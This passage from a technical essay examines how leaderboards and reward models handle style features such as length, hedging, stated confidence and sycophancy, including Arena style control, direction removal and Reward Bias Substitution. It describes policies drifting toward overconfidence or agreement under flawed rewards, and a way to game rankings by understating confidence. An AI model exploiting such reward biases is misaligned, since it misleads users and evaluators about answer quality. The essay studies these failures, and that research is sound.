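With these weights, the summary that omits the bleed scores 0.30 for the reader who takes a blood thinner and 1.00 for the reader who doesn't. No fixed penalty for omission can be right for both readers, because the bleed signals a danger to the first and is irrelevant to the second.

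The benefit-first summary still gets full marks for either reader because it includes every fact. A developer could add measures of order and proportion like those in JANUS, but JANUS compares a model's slanted summary with its neutral one, so it wouldn't detect that the neutral summary already plays down the bleed. Aiming for equal space for benefits and risks would make a rare, mild side effect look as important as a large benefit, and a bonus for mentioning risks first would put nausea at the top of a summary for someone with no serious risk.

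A reward for coverage also needs a penalty for irrelevant facts. Without one, a policy could earn full marks by listing 50 side effects with the serious bleed buried in the middle. A summary is useful because it leaves most things out, so a developer can't treat selection itself as a fault.

Assigning the weights is easiest when later events reveal what mattered. In *AuditFraudBench* (2026), annotators compared passages from company reports with evidence from enforcement cases to judge whether the passages were misleading. For example, a company might attribute its growth to customer demand without mentioning that it had recorded sales too early. Annotators can tell from the enforcement evidence which fact is missing and why investors needed it.

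Medical guidelines could serve a similar purpose for common treatments, but many questions have no such reference. If someone asks whether to accept a job in another city, a higher salary may matter most to one person and distance from an aging parent to another. The user would have to supply these priorities, and a model that doesn't know them may need to ask before deciding what to put first.

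## What happens when mixed features are removed or controlled for as style

Scoring a mixed feature against the facts requires an answer key, the text of a source or a list of what matters to the reader. Developers can much more easily treat the feature as style and remove its effect, as they already do for length. They can do this in the regression that produces leaderboard scores, inside a reward model or in the data used to train one.

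### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes between two anonymous answers. In 2024 its operators introduced style control, which adds measured features such as length to the regression to separate their effect from model quality. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains the method. The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with a strength *s* for each model. Style control adds a term for each feature *k*:

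$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here *z<sub>k</sub>* measures how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, and the regression estimates *γ<sub>k</sub>*, the advantage that the feature brings. The first version had four features: length in tokens and the numbers of markdown headers, bold phrases and lists. For each feature, LMSYS first divides the difference between the two answers' values by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then normalizes the results so that the features' coefficients are comparable.

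| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters most. Between equally strong models, a one-unit lead in length gives a 56% chance of winning. The coefficient for lists falls by almost three-quarters once the regression includes length, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long. So the measured effect of even a plainly stylistic feature depends on what else the analyst controls for.

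The controls changed the ranking considerably. The table shows some of the changes overall and on a subset of hard prompts.

| Model | Overall rank, before → after | Hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

In a later post, Arena also controlled for the number of emoji and the tone of each answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, classified tone on a five-level scale from very negative to very positive. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked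 the model to insult them.

Tone is less clearly a matter of style than bold type is. The classifier's instructions are to score supportive answers as positive and mildly critical ones as negative, judging only the style and ignoring the user's messages. But a reply that points out a serious flaw in a business plan may still come across as critical, and the regression would then treat it the same way whether or not the plan has that flaw. LMSYS also suggests common refusal words as a possible style feature, although declining to answer changes what the user learns as well as how the answer sounds.

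### What controlling for confidence would do

Neither set of controls includes stated confidence. Suppose a leaderboard added it as a control, and consider two calibrated models. Model A is right 90% of the time and Model B 60% of the time, and each model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Their mistakes are independent. Voters check the facts, choose the right answer when only one is right, and toss a coin otherwise.

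A alone is right in 36% of comparisons (0.9 × 0.4), and B alone in 6% (0.6 × 0.1). A also wins half of the remaining 58%, so it wins 65% overall, which corresponds to a lead of 0.62 points.

Now suppose that the voters can't check anything and simply lean toward the surer answer, choosing A 65% of the time. The votes look exactly the same. In both cases the regression has to satisfy

$$s_A - s_B + 0.3\gamma = 0.62$$

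where 0.3 is the gap in stated confidence. One solution gives A the whole lead as strength and sets *γ* to zero. Another makes the models equally strong and sets *γ* to about 2.1. The votes can't decide between credit for being right and credit for sounding sure. More models wouldn't help as long as each one always states the same confidence, because the regression can offset any value of *γ* by adjusting the models' strengths.

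Real models vary their confidence from question to question, which lets the regression estimate *γ*. But this is worse for A. If both models are calibrated and the voters check the facts, A's chance of winning a comparison in which the models state confidence *q<sub>A</sub>* and *q<sub>B</sub>* is

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(q_A - q_B)$$

The formula doesn't depend on the model's identity. Once the regression controls for stated confidence, the estimated effect of the model is close to zero, so A and B score about the same even though A is correct 50% more often.

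Two miscalibrated models, C and D, show what the adjusted ranking measures. Both are right 60% of the time, like B, but C always states 90% confidence and D always states 30%. If most of the votes involve calibrated models, *γ* stays near 2.1, and the scores relative to B are roughly as follows.

| Model | Right | Says | Score without the control | Score with the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | +0.62 | 0 |
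| B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 60% | 90% | 0 | −0.62 |
| D | 60% | 30% | 0 | +0.62 |

The adjusted score measures how much better a model does than its stated confidence would predict. It correctly ranks C last, but it also ranks D above A. A developer could raise a model's rank by training it to understate its confidence, without making any answer more accurate.

LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that something it doesn't measure, such as step-by-step reasoning on a hard question, could make an answer both longer and better. This problem is more serious when controlling for confidence, because the unmeasured factor is whether the answer is right, and a ranking on factual questions should mostly reflect that. An analyst with an answer key could add correctness to the regression, but would then have little need for votes to rank models on those questions.

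### Removing a direction from a reward model

The linear correction that failed for sycophancy did better for hedging. Fein and colleagues apply it to the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents an answer just before the reward model's final layer. They take direct and hedged versions of the same answers, average the hidden states of each version and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction *p* that stands for hedging. They then replace each hidden state *h* with

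$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

When *α* is 1, the hidden state has no component left along that direction. If the final layer is linear with weights *w*, as is usual, the score falls by *α*(*p* · *h*)(*w* · *p*). The method therefore resembles style control, except that it measures the feature inside the reward model instead of counting it in the text.

After this correction, the reward models penalized hedges less heavily. On questions where a model ranked the correct answer first, it still preferred direct wording, and on the other questions it now preferred hedged wording. All five models showed this pattern, which is what Fein and colleagues' standard for hedging requires.

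The results for stated confidence are more mixed. Fein and colleagues built a direction for each of their "low", "medium" and "high" confidence labels and removed all three at different strengths. The table shows the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it had ranked the correct answer first.

| Reward model | Unchanged | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 1.0 | *α* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
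| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

At full strength, the correction doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by almost two-thirds for Skywork-Llama-8B, which had been the best of the five. At a strength of 1.5, the correlation vanished for both. That strength overcorrects, leaving half of the directions' original effect with the opposite sign.

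Removing a direction can help one reward model and harm another. Suppose a model scores "high" above "low" by 3 points when it has the right answer and by 2 points when it doesn't. It always prefers "high", so we can't tell from its preference whether it is right. If the removed direction accounts for a constant 2.5 points, the remaining margins are +0.5 and −0.5, and the model now prefers "high" only when it is right, because the bias no longer hides the difference between the two cases. But if the whole margin lies along the removed direction, both margins drop to zero and that difference is lost too.

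Fein and colleagues explain the difference between models similarly. They expect the directions to capture mostly bias in a strongly biased model, and useful information about confidence in a less biased one. This fits the table, but Skywork-Llama-8B had also been among the models most biased against hedging, so a test of one expression of doubt doesn't reliably predict how the correction will affect another.

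The best strength also differs from model to model. For Skywork-Llama-8B, even the best setting raised the correlation by only 0.003, less than the margin of error. A developer who identifies a "confidence direction" has to use questions with known answers to determine how much of it to keep, rather than deleting it entirely.

The damage wouldn't show up on standard benchmarks. The five models averaged 70.1% accuracy on RewardBench 2 both before and after the correction for hedging. Fein and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 compare responses that the original and corrected reward models ranked differently, and it judged that the ones the corrected models preferred expressed more uncertainty. The correction therefore carries over to new prompts, but neither test shows whether the extra uncertainty was justified.

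### Why a correction can pass its tests and fail in training

Benchmarks like these use a fixed set of answers, but a policy keeps writing new ones. *Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares three authors with the study by Fein and colleagues, examines how correcting one bias can push a policy toward another.

It defines a feature as spurious if, once the prompt and the answer's other features are known, the feature tells you nothing more about the true reward. Let *x* be the prompt, *R* the true reward, *φ<sub>i</sub>* the feature and *φ<sub>−i</sub>* all the others. The condition is

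$$E[R \mid x, \phi_i, \phi_{-i}] = E[R \mid x, \phi_{-i}]$$

on the data used for testing. Mixed features fit this definition badly, because their status depends on the dataset. Where hedging has an average effect of zero, as in the earlier example with 60% of answers right, it could count as spurious. With easier or harder questions it would not, although the word "probably" means the same thing throughout.

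The paper counts a change in another feature as substitution only if that feature is spurious. If confidence predicts correctness in the test data, it counts as relevant, so a shift toward overconfidence is not counted as substitution. Any resulting loss of quality would count as overcorrection. The researchers acknowledge that classifying each feature as either relevant or spurious can't separate its informative and misleading parts, and they call their definition conservative for that reason.

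The paper's main theorem is that no test on fixed data can certify a correction, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. The proof uses an artificial case with three features, which can be called length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone. The flawed reward is the sum of all three, and the correction subtracts length. The features are uncorrelated in the test data, so the results are the same whichever starting model the developer later trains.

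But the starting models differ in what accompanies length in their own answers. Let *ρ<sub>LC</sub>* and *ρ<sub>LQ</sub>* be the correlations of length with confidence and quality in those answers. Compared with training on the flawed reward, the correction changes the policy's averages by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}$$

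Rewarding length also increases whatever tends to accompany length. Removing that reward also removes the increase, whether it was good or bad.

| *ρ<sub>LC</sub>* | *ρ<sub>LQ</sub>* | Confidence | Quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | Unchanged | Rises | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Falls | Rises | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | Slightly above 0 | Falls | Falls slightly | Substitution |
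| 0 | 0.5 | Unchanged | Falls | Overcorrection |

Confidence falls in the case labeled "substitution", which qualifies because the definition counts a change in either direction. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. The researchers chose the correlations to produce each outcome.

A second theorem shows that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by training or selecting with both the original and the corrected reward, then comparing the resulting answers on true quality and on every other spurious feature. The paper recommends using at least two different starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. The first theorem doesn't apply to Chatbot Arena, which already judges answers from finished models, but Chatbot Arena doesn't report how those other features changed.

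This problem occurred in the paper's experiment, where training with a length penalty made a small Llama model overconfident. The table compares results with no penalty and with the larger of the two penalties, each averaged over four runs.

| Measure | No penalty | Larger penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
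| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called this a success. The shift toward confidence may not explain all of the harm, because stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points. Shorter answers may also leave less room to work out a fact before stating it, which could lower accuracy regardless of how the reward model scores confidence.

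Length is also linked to agreement. Eight models replied to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. Other users had decided that they had. Replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favor agreement, though the policy's sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training run.

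Corrections for length alone can fail in the same way. The researchers retested a method from Huang and colleagues that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Across all prompts together, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But in policy training, answers are compared with other answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newest reward models gave higher rewards to shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whichever direction that had been. For one reward model, the correction made picking the best of many solutions to school mathematics problems 3.6 points less accurate.

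Finally, the paper surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to certify success. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only in the paper's own retests. One of those two is the method of Fein and colleagues, which improved results for four reward models out of five. Another 12 works tested the resulting policies and reported gains, but measured too few other features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the change in a policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's answers, which doesn't show that the methods failed, but does mean that a length correction could have made a model overconfident without anyone noticing.

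### Rewriting the same content in different styles

A more direct way to separate style from content is to rewrite an answer in a different style while keeping its content fixed. Bharadwaj and colleagues used pairs rewritten this way both to measure bias and to correct it. To correct it, they took existing pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, which produced training pairs in which the answer with the feature always loses.

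On average, disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The gains depended on the feature.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Lists and similar structure | +4.7 |

The largest improvement was for vagueness, which is hardly a matter of style, since a vague answer makes different claims from a specific one. Results for lists, the clearest case of style, got worse. The outcome seems to depend on whether people want less of the feature in nearly every case. The test questions on vagueness were about research on language processing, where a specific answer is almost always better. But people often like lists, and they preferred the sycophantic rewrites about half the time. Training pairs in which the answer with the feature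 always loses can only lower the score a reward model gives that feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the setbacks on lists and sycophancy to overcorrection, because the original reward models had not favored those features more than people did.

Rewriting can also change more than intended. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to adopt one of 12 styles, with instructions as simple as "Please be concise". A judge model then compared each reply with one written without the instruction. The judge rated the concise reply more expert only 25.6% of the time and more helpful 23.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

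Asking for both qualities didn't solve the problem. The table shows how often replies from Llama 3, one of the models, beat ordinary replies on each quality.

| Instruction | Seemed more concise | Seemed more expert |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 81% | 28% |
| Be expert | 48% | 71% |
| Be concise and expert | 48% | 71% |
| Be concise, with expertise added to the model's activations | 37% | 66% |

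The combined instruction gave almost exactly the same result as asking for expertise alone. This may be because readers, including judge models, recognize expertise partly by detail, which takes more words. Not every pair of styles conflicts like this. When the researchers asked another model, Qwen3, to be polite and efficient, its replies usually seemed both. But the study measured only how replies seemed to one small judge model, which may favor longer replies, so it doesn't show that the concise replies contained less expertise.

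In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) wanted to measure hype separately from the strength of a paper's results. They had a language model extract the methods, experiments and results from 8,485 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Thirty LLM personas, ranging from a sleep-deprived PhD student to imitations of famous researchers, were each used to write a new abstract from this material, within 15 words of the original's length. GPT-4o then judged whether the real abstract or the persona's made stronger claims, and a Bradley-Terry model converted these judgments into a score.

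The scores were fairly stable. When Qiu and colleagues split the personas into two random groups of 15, the groups' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.89. Rhetorical strength rose sharply after 2023, mostly tracking the use of language models for writing. More visionary abstracts later attracted more citations and media coverage, even after controlling for peer reviewers' evaluations.

But two texts can report the same evidence and still make different claims. Qiu and colleagues define a stronger style as one that generalizes a method's applicability and emphasizes its novelty and impact, and a weaker style as one that specifies prerequisites and limitations. Suppose a method worked on three sets of photographs. "Our method improves the recognition of photographs" and "Our method improves computer vision" describe the same experiment, but the second makes a broader claim that the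 experiment may not support.

The score is therefore better understood as a measure of how much an abstract claims relative to its evidence. That is more useful for training than a pure measure of style, because it detects exaggeration that counting promotional words can miss. It still doesn't show which persona got the claims right. An abstract could score low because it is accurate or undersells a real advance, so rewarding low scores would have the same flaw as rewarding hedges.

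### The case for a rough correction

Style control is still useful for formatting, because adjusting for bold type doesn't risk penalizing true claims. The unadjusted ranking is not neutral either. Before the adjustment, Grok-2 mini tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for sixth place, and part of its score came from length and markdown. A leaderboard can also publish both rankings so readers can compare them, as Chatbot Arena did.

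Corrections inside a reward model can work too. The length correction from Fein and colleagues reduced the average within-prompt correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04 on a set of general instructions. On school mathematics problems, where each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions, average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. These tests selected among new answers, which is closer to what *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends than using a fixed benchmark.

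The best argument for applying a flat correction to mixed features is that it can prevent damage, even though it can't teach good judgment. Suppose a reward model takes one point off every hedged answer, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a direct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The starting model from the earlier example would then answer directly more than 99.9% of the time, whether or not it could answer correctly.

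If the developer adds 0.8 points back to every hedged answer, the remaining penalty of 0.2 multiplies the odds by only e², or about 7.4.

| Reward for hedging | Direct when it knows | Direct when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before training | 90% | 10% |
| Penalty of 1 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Penalty of 0.2, after a rough correction | 98.5% | 45% |

The policy's tone gives readers some indication of whether an answer is true, but only with the rough correction. The correction uses no information about which answers are true. It works because the starting model already hedged in the right places, and the correction stops training from overriding that habit. A model that hedged badly before training would still hedge badly afterward.

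The correction also has to be fairly accurate. If it left a penalty of 0.5, the policy would answer directly 94% of the time when it didn't know. Reward models don't penalize every hedge equally. AllenAI-Llama-8B favored hedged wrong answers on PlausibleQA but not elsewhere, so a single flat correction for that model would be too small on some questions and too large on others. A developer who relies on a flat correction has to remeasure the remaining bias as training proceeds, using the answers the policy is writing at that point.
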